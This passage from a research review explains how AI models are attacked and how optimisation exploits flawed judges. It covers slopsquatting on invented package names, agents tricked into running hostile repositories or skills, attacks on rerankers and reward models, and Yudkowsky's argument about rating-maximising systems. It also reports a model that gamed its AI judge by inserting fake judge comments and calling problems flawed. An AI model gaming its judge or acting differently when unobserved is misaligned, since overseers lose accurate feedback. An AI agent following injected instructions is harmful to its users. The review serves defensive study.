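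| gpt-6-luna | 95.0% | 20.9% | 88.2% | 77.2% |
| GLiNER2.5 | 65.0% | 33.1% | 99.4% | 98.1% |

Accuracy predicted these results poorly. Clef and gpt-6-luna are almost equally accurate, but the search succeeded 19 percentage points more often against gpt-6-luna. The template results were also misleading for decider-4b, which looked safer than clef until the search began adapting to it.

A successful search took a median of 17 to 72 queries, depending on the model, and cost between 0.2 and 2 cents. At that price, an attacker can profit from forcing almost any decision worth more than a few cents, unless someone notices the added text. The text often openly states the answer the attacker wants, so a human reader would probably notice it, but many companies have a person review only low-confidence decisions. Birur and colleagues found that a confidence threshold didn't reliably stop the attack.

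The comparison with an average template overstates how much adaptation helps an attacker who can try several templates and accept any wrong answer. When Birur and colleagues tried the templates for every wrong option, JEV 1.14 kept its correct answer on 55.0% of examples, compared with 39.6% under the search. For gpt-6-luna, the figures were 6.7% and 1.7%. The search had more queries, text written for each example and feedback from the probabilities, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects. Where the search failed, it had stopped making progress before its 256-query limit, so a longer or different search might have succeeded.

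The success of an attack also depends on the interface used to reach the model. Birur and colleagues attacked gpt-6-luna through OpenAI's interface for decisions and through its ordinary chat interface, where they estimated the probabilities from nine answers at a time. The search succeeded 88.2% of the time through the decision interface and 76.5% through chat, or 59.9% when the model reasoned at length before answering. Text that had worked through the decision interface succeeded 28.0% of the time when they reused it in chat, so a tester who only replayed the old attacks would have concluded that chat was much safer than it was.

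## Invented software names and web addresses that attackers register

An attacker can also exploit a model's errors without sending it anything. If a model often recommends a program that doesn't exist, an attacker can publish software under that name and wait for people to follow the recommendation.

Most programs rely on packages, which are bundles of code that other people have published. Programmers download them by name from public registries, mainly PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Anyone with an email address can publish a package under an unused name, and installing a package can run its code immediately. Language models that write programs also recommend packages to install. If the model invented the name, the installation usually fails, but if an attacker has registered that name, the command installs the attacker's code. Security researchers call this attack slopsquatting.

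The attack works only if a model invents the same name repeatedly, an attacker finds and registers that name, and someone installs the package without checking it. The installer may be an AI agent, a program in which a model can act for its user, for example by running commands. There is strong evidence that invented names recur, some evidence that outsiders register them, and very little evidence about how many people install the packages.

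### How often an invented name comes back

Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024) made the first large measurement of invented package names in *We Have a Package for You!*, presented at USENIX Security in 2025. They had 16 models write 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code. About half of the prompts were questions from Stack Overflow, and a language model wrote the rest from descriptions of popular packages. Of the 2.23 million packages the models named, 19.7% didn't exist. The rate was 5.2% for the commercial models, all from OpenAI, and 21.7% for the open ones. The models invented 205,474 different names.

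To find out whether the names recur, they took 500 prompts that had produced an invented name and ran each one ten more times. The same name came back in all ten runs for 43% of the prompts and in none for 39%. They also report that 58% of the names came back more than once, which puts the overall repeat rate between 46% and 57%. Because most names came back either every time or never, an attacker learns little from seeing a name once but can usually find out whether it recurs by running the same prompt ten more times.

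This test covered four models and only Python. It also used identical prompts, but a victim usually words a request differently from the attacker.

Attackers can't easily guess the invented names without querying a model. Only 13.4% of the invented Python names were within two characters of a real package's name, and nearly half differed from every real name by at least six characters. Another 8.7% were real packages in JavaScript but not in Python. Of the distinct invented names, 81% came from only one of the 16 models.

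### Names that five models share

In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) gave the same prompts to five newer models in April 2026: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2. Across 199,840 answers, 3.6% (Haiku) to 5.0% (GPT-5.4-mini) of the packages each model named didn't exist, about the same rate as the best commercial models in 2024. DeepSeek, the only one with public weights, was no worse than the others. Between 2.2% and 3.4% of each model's answers contained at least one invented name. The prompts had been public since January 2025, so the models may have trained on them, which would make these rates too low.

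These figures come from the fourth version of the paper, published in November 2026. Earlier versions reported 127 names that all five models invented, 53 of which an outsider could register, and many articles still repeat those numbers. The new version counts 104 shared names and doesn't update the number open to registration. The count fell mainly because the earlier versions had mistaken 26 names in correct code for inventions. A Python program can load a package under a different name from the one used to install it, as with the image library Pillow. Churilov also replaced an outdated list of packages with checks against the live registries, used two methods for each registry, and repeated the checks at least 12 hours later.

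Other studies have made similar mistakes. Djire, Barr and colleagues (2026) found in *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* that counting Python's standard library modules as invented packages can inflate the measured hallucination rate by up to 9.4 percentage points. Churilov checked for this mistake and found no cases.

The 104 shared names are less than 5% of the 2,282 names the five models invented, but they account for 42% of all mentions of invented names (2,699 of 6,363). Each shared name came up 26 times on average, and each of the others fewer than two times. Since Churilov ran each prompt only once per model, most of these repeats must have come from different prompts or different models. An attacker can therefore expect a shared name to reach people who word their requests differently and use different companies' models. This is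 compatible with the earlier finding that most names come from one model, because the few shared names come up much more often.

Four of the 16 shared JavaScript names belong to a part of npm that an organisation controls, so outsiders can't register them. The security company Socket judged the other 12 to be registrable. Just over half of the 104 shared names differ by one character from the name of a registered package, so a tool that looks for typing errors might catch them.

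The search cost about $1,160 in model usage fees, or roughly $11 per shared name, and registration is free. If 10,000 people a month ask questions for which a model suggests a particular invented name half of the time, and 1% of those who see it install the package without checking, the attacker gets 50 installations a month. At that rate, the attacker would recover the cost almost immediately. Nobody has measured what share of people install without checking.

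### Whether outsiders register the names

An accident let Churilov test whether publishing invented names attracts attackers. On April 29, 2026, Churilov privately sent the list of shared names to PyPI's security team and Socket. The next day, Churilov accidentally uploaded it to a public code repository, where it stayed until November 7. If attackers look for such lists, they should have registered the published names more often than similar unpublished ones.

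Before checking the registries, Churilov committed in writing to comparing the 104 published names with 128 unpublished names that exactly four of the five models had invented, matching names of similar frequency and length. Among the matched names, outsiders had registered 0 of 87 published names and 2 of 101 unpublished ones, a difference of −2.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval −6.9 to +2.5).

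There is no sign that publication attracted attackers, but the test could easily have missed an effect. With groups of this size, it could reliably detect only a rise from 1% to about 10.5%. If publication had tripled the registration rate from 1% to 3%, there would still have been a 7% chance of finding no registrations among 87 names. Few people may have seen the list, since an archived copy had only 20 downloads. Nobody could have registered many of the published names anyway, because PyPI's rules left only 41 of the disclosed Python names open to registration, according to its security team, which did not identify them.

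Outsiders registered 25 of the 2,282 invented names, or 1.1%, within about six months. One was among the 104 published names and 24 were among the 2,178 unpublished ones. One package contained malware, and npm removed it. Two were empty, including the one with a published name. Churilov didn't inspect the other 22. Attackers could have registered them, but so could researchers reserving names to protect people, or developers who happened to choose the same name. To tell whether 1.1% is unusually high, we would need to know how often people register equally plausible names that no model has suggested.

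At least 23 other names that the models suggested had hosted malware before the test. The registries had removed the malware, but the models still recommended the names. Attackers therefore sometimes choose names that models also suggest, but they didn't necessarily get those names from a model. They may have expected people to make the same mistakes, or the models may have learned the names from traces that the malicious packages left online.

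### Code repositories and agent skills

AI agents can complete the chain without a person looking at the name. In *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (July 2026), Spira, Cohen and colleagues tested what happens when a user asks an agent to fetch a project from GitHub, the largest code-sharing site. A project's address includes its owner's account name, but users often give only the project's name and leave the agent to work out the owner's.

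Spira and colleagues first asked six models directly for the command to fetch each of 15 projects, 100 times per model. The models gave a wrong address 92.4% of the time for ten popular projects from 2025, but only 0.9% of the time for five famous projects created between 2013 and 2018. They were right only about projects that existed before their training data ended. In 27% of the answers about recent projects, the models invented an owner whose account name nobody had taken. Many of these names followed such a simple pattern that an attacker could predict them without querying a model. The vulnerable projects are also easy to find, because GitHub publishes lists of currently popular projects.

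An agent can avoid the error by searching the web first. In tests, the coding agent Cursor CLI fetched the right project in 93.4% of the runs in which it searched and 0.9% of those in which it didn't. Whether it searched depended on both the model and the wording, so a user can't choose one safe wording for all models. When told to clone a project (download a copy), the agent searched in 99% of runs with Gemini 3 Flash and 21% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. When asked to print the command for cloning it, the agent searched in 2% and 49% of runs, respectively.

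Skills are add-ons that let an AI assistant do new tasks. The assistant OpenClaw gets them from a marketplace called ClawHub, where a skill's displayed title can differ from the identifier needed to install it. Spira and colleagues asked OpenClaw, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, to install 14 skills by title. In 127 of 140 attempts, it tried to use an identifier that nobody had registered. The researchers had picked skills whose names looked easy to confuse, so the rate for an average skill is probably lower.

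They then registered harmless copies under the invented names and recorded whether each application fetched them. On their own computers, they added hostile instructions to the copies and recorded whether the application ran the attacker's code or misused its own tools, for example by sending out a summary of the conversation. The last two columns give the success rate for the whole attack, including the fetching.

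| Application and model | Fetched | Fetched the researchers' copy | Ran the attacker's code | Misused its own tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor, Sonnet 4.5 | Repository | 7 of 20 | 25% | not tested |
| Cursor, GPT-5.2 Codex | Repository | 7 of 20 | not tested | 20% |
| Cursor CLI, Grok Code | Repository | 17 of 20 | 30% | not tested |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 2.5 | Repository | 10 of 20 | 20% | 35% |
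| Windsurf, SWE-1.5 | Repository | 20 of 20 | 65% | not tested |
| Copilot Chat, GPT-4.1 | Repository | 7 of 20 | 35% | not tested |
| Cline, KAT-Coder-Pro V1 | Repository | 11 of 20 | 45% | not tested |
| OpenClaw, GPT-5.4 Codex | Skill | 10 of 10 | 40% | 100% |
| OpenClaw, Sonnet 4.6 | Skill | 10 of 10 | 100% | 100% |
| OpenClaw, Opus 4.6 | Skill | 8 of 10 | 80% | 80% |
| ZeroClaw, Sonnet 4.6 | Skill | 10 of 10 | 100% | 100% |
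| NanoClaw, Sonnet 4.6 | Skill | 10 of 10 | 100% | 100% |

The samples are too small to rank most of the applications. A success rate of 20% in 20 trials is compatible with a true rate from 8% to 42%, and ten successes in ten trials are compatible with a true rate as low as 74%. All the repository results also come from a single project. But the attacks worked on every application at least some of the time, and an attacker who registers a popular name doesn't need a high success rate. GPT-5.4 Codex was better than the others at refusing to run hostile code from a skill because it read the skill's scripts first.

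In this demonstration, the hostile versions did not have to get past the platforms' own checks. ClawHub replied that its automated reviews block malicious skills, but Spira and colleagues cite one study that found such checks easy to evade and another that found 824 malicious skills on ClawHub. ClawHub is considering reserving the riskiest names. GitHub answered that creating a project under an available name is expected behaviour, not a security flaw. OpenAI and Anthropic said that such errors fall outside their programmes that reward people for reporting security flaws. Google passed the report to a product team.

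### Invented web addresses

Models also invent web addresses. For *Phantom Squatting*, published in June 2026, researchers in Unit 42 at the security company Palo Alto Networks asked two models 685,339 questions about 913 brands. They designed the questions to make the models invent addresses. The models produced 2.1 million different addresses, 37% of which led nowhere.

Unit 42 counts about 250,000 domains among these that anyone could register. That is hard to reconcile with its own breakdown, in which only 10.8% of the dead addresses, or about 87,000, had an unregistered domain. The rest had an invented page or subdomain on what Unit 42 describes as an existing site, and outsiders can't normally register those.

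Unit 42 then watched for new registrations. In March 2026, both models invented an address resembling that of a national postal service's online marketplace. Someone registered the domain 23 days later and put up a site that stole card and bank details. Another domain, resembling a postal service's, appeared 51 days after the models produced it and offered a malicious Android app. Unit 42 also describes fake betting sites that appeared 40 and 45 days after the models produced their addresses.

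These attacks were real, but they don't show that the attackers got the addresses from a model, or that a model sent anyone to them. The fake marketplace's creator built it with an AI coding assistant, but that isn't evidence of where the address came from. Phishers often register a brand's name with a word such as "login" added, and models may come up with the same obvious combinations. In another case, an attacker had registered a fake bank address 11 months before Unit 42's models produced it. If a watch list contains many thousands of plausible addresses, phishers will register some of them even without using a model. To rule this out, Unit 42 would need to compare its list with equally plausible addresses that the models never produced. The predictions may still be useful to defenders, who can watch these domains before anyone registers them.

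None of these studies documents a model leading a victim to an attacker's package, repository or website. The closest evidence is an earlier experiment by Lanyado, which Spracklen and colleagues cite. Lanyado published a package under a name that models had invented, people downloaded it, and other projects began to depend on it. The experiment shows that an invented name can spread into real software, but the download figures alone don't show how many people downloaded the package because a model suggested it.

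### Checking whether a name exists

Looking up a software name in the registry before installing it catches an invented name only until an attacker registers that name. Before then, the installation would fail anyway. The check can still be worth doing because it keeps invented names out of code and documentation, where an attacker could exploit them later.

A list of approved packages would also stop newly registered names. But someone has to keep the list up to date, and it blocks legitimate new packages until they are added.

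*Names Can Hurt* (Raj and Sahu, 2026) adds a second check for package names that do exist. A classifier uses the name and information about the package, such as how many maintainers it has and whether it links to a GitHub page. In tests with two Llama models, the combined checks flagged 179 of 823 package mentions. Half of the flagged names were already on PyPI, so an existence check alone would have missed them.

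Raj and Sahu describe these packages as squats or poor-quality lookalikes, but they didn't show that any were malicious. At least 54 of the 90 flags on existing packages were for names that programs correctly use to import well-known libraries, so much of the flagged code may have been correct. The classifier also gets 82% of its signal from the number of maintainers and the GitHub link, both of which an attacker could probably fake.

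When the smaller model kept failing, Raj and Sahu passed the request to a larger model from the same family. The larger model produced acceptable code for only 14 of 85 such requests. They recommend a backup from a different family, although this won't always help, given the 104 shared names.

Spira and colleagues suggest requiring agents to search the web before every download. This would prevent most of the errors in their GitHub tests, but for one project whose name resembled others, the agent still gave a wrong address about half the time despite searching. On ClawHub, an attacker can also write a description that makes a fake skill rank above the real one.

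### Changing how the model chooses its words

Language models choose words partly at random, but blocking unlikely words did not reduce how often they invented names. Spracklen and colleagues tried several such limits, and the rate rose slightly, by 1.16% on average. This fits the repeat test, since a name that comes back in ten runs out of ten must be among the model's most likely choices. Lowering the temperature, which controls how random the choice is, did reduce the rate for all four models.

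Djire and colleagues compared seven defences that work while the model is answering and don't require retraining. They tested each defence on eight small open models, with one to eight billion parameters, in four programming languages. Some requests were ordinary, and others were hostile and told the model to use a package that doesn't exist. The table shows the percentage of suggested packages that don't exist, averaged over all 32 combinations of model and language.

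| Defence | Ordinary requests | Hostile requests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 73% |
| Adding descriptions of real packages to the prompt (retrieval) | 18% | 59% |
| Asking the model to check and revise its answer | 26% | 60% |
| Always picking the likeliest word | 26% | 75% |
| Letting a second model choose when the first is unsure | 27% | 74% |
| Favouring words that a large model rates higher than a small one does | 30% | 75% |
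| Comparing the model's early and late layers at selected words | 34% | 81% |
| Comparing early and late layers at every word | 38% | 85% |

Retrieval worked best on average but raised the rate of invented names for JavaScript by 12.7 percentage points. Methods that only change how the model picks words gave little or no protection against hostile requests. They never check whether a package exists, and the request itself makes the false name more likely. Always picking the most likely word reduces the number of invented names, but a given prompt then produces the same ones every time, so an attacker can predict them more easily.

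Djire and colleagues count any registered name as valid, so a defence that steered a model away from unregistered names and towards one that an attacker had registered would score as an improvement.

Retraining can have a larger effect. Spracklen and colleagues took the answers from their main experiment, filtered out the invented packages and trained DeepSeek Coder further on the remaining 560,000. The rate at which it invented packages fell from 16.1% to 2.7%, but the share of problems it solved on a standard coding test also fell, from 51.4% to 25.3%.

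### Defences that learn from the registry

Spracklen, Koushanfar and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Ghostbusters*, found a way to avoid most of that loss. Their method, adaptive unlearning, has the model write code and checks each package name against a list of real packages. Training then makes the real names more likely and the invented ones less likely, while keeping the rest of the code close to what the model would have written before. The system rewrites prompts that no longer produce invented names and repeats the process, so that the model learns to avoid inventing names in general, not just for particular prompts. This cut the rate of invented names by 88% on new prompts, and the model did about as well as before on standard coding tests.

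The training treats real and invented names in opposite ways. If the model writes a name with probability p, the penalty that training tries to reduce is

−log p, if the registry lists the name

log(1 + (p/p₀)^β), if it doesn't

where p₀ is the probability that the original model gave the name and β is a positive constant that controls how strongly training suppresses it. (This treats the name as a single word.) Suppose p₀ is 0.2 and β is 1. If the registry doesn't list the name, the penalty starts at 0.69 and falls to 0.05 as p drops to 0.01, so training teaches the model to stop using the name. If the registry does list it, the penalty starts at 1.61 and falls to 0.11 as p rises to 0.9, so training teaches the model to use it more.

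If an attacker registers an invented name before the defensive training, that training can make the model recommend the malicious package more often. Churilov reports that the inventors of adaptive unlearning recognise this risk and call it oracle poisoning. It should be rare at present, because outsiders registered only about 1% of the invented names within six months. But an attacker would choose the names that models invent most often, and a few could be enough. Developers can reduce the risk by training with an older copy of the registry, although the model would then learn to avoid genuine packages added since.

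## Scores with predictable errors, and what selection does to them

An attacker who registers an invented package name corrupts the score that adaptive unlearning trains on. A flawed score can also do harm when nobody attacks it. Anyone who keeps the output with the highest score tends to keep good outputs, but also outputs that the judge overrates. (A judge is any person or model whose score decides which outputs to reward or choose.)

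### Choosing the best of sixteen

Suppose an editor has a language model write 16 drafts of an article and publishes the one that a judge scores highest. Each score is the draft's true quality plus an error. Quality and error are independent, each normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so the scores have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41.

The largest of 16 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. The scores have a standard deviation of 1.41, so the winning score is on average 1.77 × 1.41 = 2.50 above the mean. Quality and error contribute equally to the spread of the scores, so they contribute equally to the winner's lead. On average, the published draft is 1.25 standard deviations better than a typical draft, and the judge overrates it by 1.25. The improvement in quality is therefore only half as large as the lead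 in score. A judge who made no errors would have picked a draft that was on average 1.77 standard deviations better than a typical one.

Statisticians call this the winner's curse. If quality has standard deviation σ_q and error σ_e, the winner's expected quality and error are

quality = m σ_q² / √(σ_q² + σ_e²)

error = m σ_e² / √(σ_q² + σ_e²)

where m is the expected maximum of N standard normal draws. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) gives the standard result that m is at most √(2 log N) and gets close to it for large N. With 1,000 drafts, m is 3.24, and the winner's quality and error both rise to 2.29. The score becomes more misleading, but the editor still gets a better draft.

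If the judge's mood changes from one rating to the next, each rating has a new random error. The editor can then have the judge rate each draft 16 times and average the results, which cuts the error's standard deviation to 0.25. The winner's expected quality rises to 1.71 and its expected error falls to 0.11. But suppose the error is a fixed bonus for length, and the drafts vary enough in length to produce the original spread of errors. Every rating of a draft then includes the same bonus, so averaging leaves the winner's expected error at 1.25. Adding a second judge with the same bias wouldn't reduce it either. A writer who notices the bonus can also raise any draft's score by padding it.

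Selecting for high scores on a small test set can produce scores that consistently overstate accuracy. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) had Qwen models rewrite their own instructions for tasks such as school mathematics and sorting bank customers' queries. In each round, the model wrote four new versions, scored them on a fixed set of questions, and kept the best one if it beat the current version. The final score was higher than accuracy on separate questions by 13 to 20 percentage points when the set had 16 questions, and by 1 to 5 points when it had 256. Rescoring on the same 16 questions wouldn't reveal the overestimate, because the chosen instruction happened to suit them.

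In the exploratory runs, only 4% to 39% of the rewrites after the first round were real improvements. Hu and Tang tried several stricter rules for accepting a rewrite, but none beat keeping whichever version scored higher. They could remove the average bias by scoring the first and current instructions on 64 questions not used in the selection, though single estimates were still off by about 6 points.

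A model can also be accurate on average and still mislead people who use its predictions to choose between options. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) describes how this happens with regularisation, a standard technique that steadies a model's estimates by making them slightly biased. If the bias affects only rare cases, such as people from a country that seldom appears in the data, it barely changes the average error. But a program that picks the decision with the best predicted outcome can choose those cases because the model overrates them, even if nobody has looked for this slice of errors.

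### Errors with heavy tails

More selection can make the outcome worse when very large errors are common enough. Suppose the score equals quality except in one draft in 1,000, where a fault adds a random bonus of 10 to 1,000 points. The highest-scoring of 10 drafts is nearly always good, with an expected quality of about 1.5. The highest-scoring of 10,000 is almost certainly the one with the largest bonus, and its expected quality is about zero, the same as for a draft picked at random.

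A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any decaying exponential as x grows. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines how heavy-tailed errors affect reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, developers train a reward model to predict which answers people prefer, then train a language model to get high scores from it. They usually penalise the language model for moving away from its original behaviour, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The paper's title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

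Kwa and colleagues prove that if the errors are heavy-tailed and quality is not, the penalty may fail to help. Some models then have arbitrarily high average reward and almost no divergence from the original, but no better quality. Such a model behaves normally nearly all the time and very rarely gives an enormously overrated answer. For example, suppose an error exceeds t with probability 1/t³. If one in 1,000 of the model's answers has an error above 1,000, its average reward rises by at least 1, at a divergence of about 0.013. If one in a million has an error above a million, the reward also rises by at least 1, but the divergence is only about 0.00003. With normal errors of standard deviation 1, raising the average error by 1 requires a divergence of at least 0.5.

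If the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, relaxing the penalty raises quality without limit. Kwa and colleagues looked at the scores that two open reward models gave to tens of thousands of texts and found them mostly consistent with light tails. They also searched for texts with extreme scores, but found only texts with modest scores, which were so improbable that a language model would gain little by producing them.

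Assuming that errors are independent of quality is a strong assumption. Suppose a judge is exactly right about very good and very bad drafts, but makes errors with a standard deviation of 2 on drafts within one standard deviation of the average. The errors average zero at every level of quality and have light tails. But a score of 6 is far more likely to come from a mediocre draft with a lucky error than from a draft whose quality is 6, so no amount of selection raises the winner's expected quality above 1. (Kwa and colleagues give this example and put the limit at 0, but their assumptions imply 1.) They suspect that some dependence between error and quality explains why Gao, Schulman and Hilton found in 2023 that true quality eventually falls when a model optimises a reward model for long enough.

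The amount of data behind a score also limits what anyone can gain by optimising it. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, assume that the quality of answers follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and that the developer has M comparisons between pairs of answers. They prove that the average gain in quality is at most

σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

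where K is the permitted divergence from the original model and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. With p = 0.1 and no limit on K, a thousand comparisons allow a gain of at most 3.3σ, and a million allow 4.9σ. Once K reaches log(1 + 2pM), further optimisation can't raise the limit and may exploit the judge's errors instead. In experiments where a large reward model stood in for people's true preferences, a curve of this shape explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results.

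### People who change to suit a score

So far, the drafts have varied by chance and the judge has picked among them. People who know how a score works can also change themselves, or what they submit, to raise it. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a school where children from homes with many books are found to do better. If the school admits pupils on that basis, parents can improve their children's chances by filling an attic with unread books.

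They model this as a game in two steps. An institution publishes a classifier f, which returns +1 for "accept" and −1 for "reject". An applicant with features x can then change them to y at a cost c(x, y), and picks the y that maximises

f(y) − c(x, y)

The institution wants its decision to be right for the applicant's original features. Since acceptance is worth 2 more than rejection, a rejected applicant changes their features to gain acceptance only if the change costs less than 2.

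Suppose the school wants to admit children from homes with at least 100 books, admission is worth 2 to each family, and each extra book costs a family 0.02. If the school sets the threshold at 100, every family with at least one book will buy enough to get in. If it sets the threshold at 199, a family with 100 books will buy the 99 more it needs for 1.98. A family with 99 books would have to spend 2, so buying them would gain it nothing overall. The school now admits exactly the children it wanted, but admitted families with fewer than 199 books have had to buy books they don't need. The school also has to know the families' costs to choose the right threshold. A rich family for which a book costs only 0.01 could start with no books and still get in.

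Hardt and colleagues show how to find a nearly optimal classifier efficiently when costs have a simple structure, as in the book example, but finding one for general costs is NP-hard. They tested their method on spam reviews from a Brazilian social network, simulating how spammers would respond, and it beat a standard classifier even when there was only a little gaming. They consider secrecy a weak defence, since details can leak and outsiders can often work out the rule from its decisions.

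*Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020) reports a field experiment in Kenya, where lenders use phone data to calculate credit scores. Some participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings if an app guessed from their phone use that they had a high income. Decision rules that took into account how hard phone use is to manipulate classified people more accurately than standard rules.

Adapting to a score isn't always cheating. If the school instead rewarded time spent reading with a child, parents who tried to raise the score might help the child learn. *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment* (2026) distinguishes features that cause the outcome from those that only correlate with it. People can improve their outcome by changing a causal feature, but changing the other kind only weakens its correlation with the outcome. An institution that relies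 on causal features can therefore stay accurate after people adapt, but it has to know which features are causal, and accuracy on past data doesn't show that.

### Language models as judges and rankers

Companies increasingly use language models to compare answers, rank search results and choose products. The best-known bias in these judgments is favouring an answer because of its position, for example because it comes first. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) compared five 2026 language models with decision models, which choose from a fixed list of answers. Position bias had almost disappeared from the language models, which scored at most 6 on the paper's measure. Jev, one of the decision models with the least position bias, scored 8. But all five language models were biased towards longer answers, while only three of the decision models were.

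Position bias is also easier to remove. A tester can show the judge both orders and average the verdicts, so each answer gets the advantage once. Swapping the order doesn't remove length bias, because an answer is the same length in either position. A judge may also favour its own writing style, since models can often recognise who wrote a text from subtle clues.

Using a different kind of judge may not help much. When the testers changed something irrelevant in a prompt, the decision models and the language models tended to change their verdicts on the same prompts. The correlation between the two groups' prompt effects was 0.95.

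In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) tested attacks on three kinds of model that score text. Retrievers find passages that may answer a search, rerankers put those passages in order, and reward models score a language model's answers. In the editing attacks, a program made up to 512 rounds of changes to an irrelevant passage or an inferior answer, keeping the versions that scored best. An attack succeeded if the passage ranked first or the answer outscored the better one. The table gives success rates before and after training the models against a mixture of attacks.

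| Attack | Retriever | Reranker | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple edits, such as typing errors and repeated words | 99.7% → 93.5% | 94.2% → 80.8% | 93.3% → 62.7% |
| Word swaps chosen with the model's gradients | 100% → 100% | 97.9% → 94.5% | 95.3% → 64.7% |
| Word swaps suggested by another language model | 100% → 100% | 93.8% → 92.4% | 99.3% → 97.0% |
| Adding an unrelated sentence to a good text | 31.2% → 10.4% | 21.1% → 0.3% | 2.3% → 0.03% |
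| Adding the search query to an irrelevant passage | 4.3% → 1.3% | 3.1% → 0.03% | not tested |

(Adding an unrelated sentence counted as a success if the score went up at all.)

The editing attacks still succeeded most of the time, but they took more work. Simple edits to fool the reward model took an average of 98 rounds before training and 276 afterwards, counting each failure as 512 rounds. An attacker only has to see the scores to carry out any of the attacks except the gradient attack.

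Training against one kind of attack often gave little protection against another. A reranker trained on simple edits became slightly more vulnerable to unrelated sentences (23.0%, up from 21.1%), and one trained on inserted text became slightly more vulnerable to all three editing attacks. The combined training avoided most of these gaps. It also slightly improved the retriever and the reranker on their ordinary tasks, but the reward model's average accuracy on two benchmarks fell from 63.3% to 62.9%.

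Sellers have a reason to look for such weaknesses when a shopping agent ranks their product descriptions. Adding an unrelated sentence to a relevant text raised the untrained reranker's score 21% of the time. If the agent uses a similar reranker and the trials are independent, a seller who tries ten sentences has about a 91% chance of finding at least one that raises the score. The seller can then leave that sentence in the description for every customer who searches in similar words.

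Tamber and colleagues also trained language models against the reward models. Those trained against a hardened reward model stayed closer to their original behaviour than those trained against the ordinary one. A separate judge, Gemini 3 Flash, compared pairs of answers, one from each group, in both orders. It preferred the first group's answers 46% of the time and the second group's 39% to 43% of the time, with the rest tied. This doesn't show that the first group's answers were more correct, since the judge may have preferred them for their length or style.

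### Yudkowsky's argument about human raters

People make predictable mistakes when they rate things, and models learn from their ratings. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2022 that training a powerful enough system on such ratings would be fatal. In *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, a 2023 dialogue on the forum LessWrong, Eli Tyre asks why, and John Wentworth defends most of the argument.

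Yudkowsky starts from the premise that human raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors". In Wentworth's example, queues might take up 95% of the time at a theme park but only 30% of the memory, so someone who rates the day afterwards will predictably overrate it. A commenter adds that most people, if asked, will say there is no limit to what society should spend to save one child from leukaemia, although they wouldn't want anyone to act on that answer.

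Yudkowsky argues that a system that learns to predict ratings accurately must also learn to predict these errors, so more ratings from the same people won't remove them. Tyre replies that a trillion varied examples of happy people might still teach a system a good enough concept of happiness. Wentworth agrees that a system would probably learn such a concept, even without labels. But training rewards high ratings, so wherever ratings and happiness differ, a system that pursues ratings does better than one that pursues happiness.

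The last step of the argument is that maximising the ratings leads the system to situations that people badly overrate, and that this kills them if the system is powerful enough. Tyre asks why a small, predictable error should be catastrophic rather than merely harmful. Wentworth answers that errors would be fine if they were small everywhere, but human ratings are wildly wrong in some situations. For instance, the system might lock the raters into suits that force their fingers onto the approval button.

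Tyre objects that training would punish such behaviour, and that a system might keep a simple aversion to harming people that it learned early on. Wentworth replies that a system that understood how it got its ratings would behave well in a simulation, because real people outside would mark it down for behaving badly, but it could act differently once it was able to control those people. Tyre finds this a reasonable guess but remains unsure, partly because GPT-4 seemed to work more like a collection of rules of thumb than a planner with a single goal. Wentworth also points out that Yudkowsky's claim only describes what happens if a system maximises human ratings, and doesn't show that training will produce such a system.

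The commenters also disagree about the mathematics. One, who had worked on the *Catastrophic Goodhart* theorems with Drake Thomas, points out that extreme selection on a flawed score can still produce extremely good results if the errors have light enough tails. Another replies that this assumes the score is true value plus noise, while in unfamiliar situations the score may be almost unrelated to true value.

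Researchers can test the earlier steps of the argument by checking whether a model learns to exploit a judge's mistakes. No experiment has tested the claim about killing people, which depends on how much power a future system has and what it ends up pursuing.

### Approval that rises while accuracy falls

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind measured how a model learns to exploit a judge. They used competition mathematics problems because a program can check the answers. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on the verdicts of a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed the same throughout. Training never used the correct answers, so the researchers could compare the judge's approval with real accuracy.

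The judge's approval kept rising, but accuracy on new problems rose to 72.6% and then fell, and the judge's verdicts became less related to whether the answer was right. The model learned to use authoritative language, declare problems flawed, and insert comments written as if by the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such comments. The judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

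Each reward was the average of eight verdicts from the judge, but averaging didn't remove the weaknesses the model was exploiting. Asking the judge to compare two solutions rather than grade one made the exploitation start sooner.

The judge here was a model, so the experiment doesn't measure how easily people are misled. Kenton and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Wen and colleagues that found training on human feedback can also encourage convincing but factually flawed answers.

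### Adding an opponent

In debate, two AI systems argue in front of a judge, so that one can point out the other's mistakes. Kenton and colleagues trained the same model to play both roles. It wrote a solution as Alice, then read that solution as Bob and wrote a critique of up to 150 words. The judge read both and gave eight verdicts on whether Alice's answer was right. Alice's reward was the share r of verdicts in her favor, and Bob's was 1 − r.

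With debate, accuracy reached 74.7% and stayed near that level instead of falling. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, and debate closed about 45% of the gap between that and training with the judge alone. The stability may matter more than the extra two points, because a developer without correct answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

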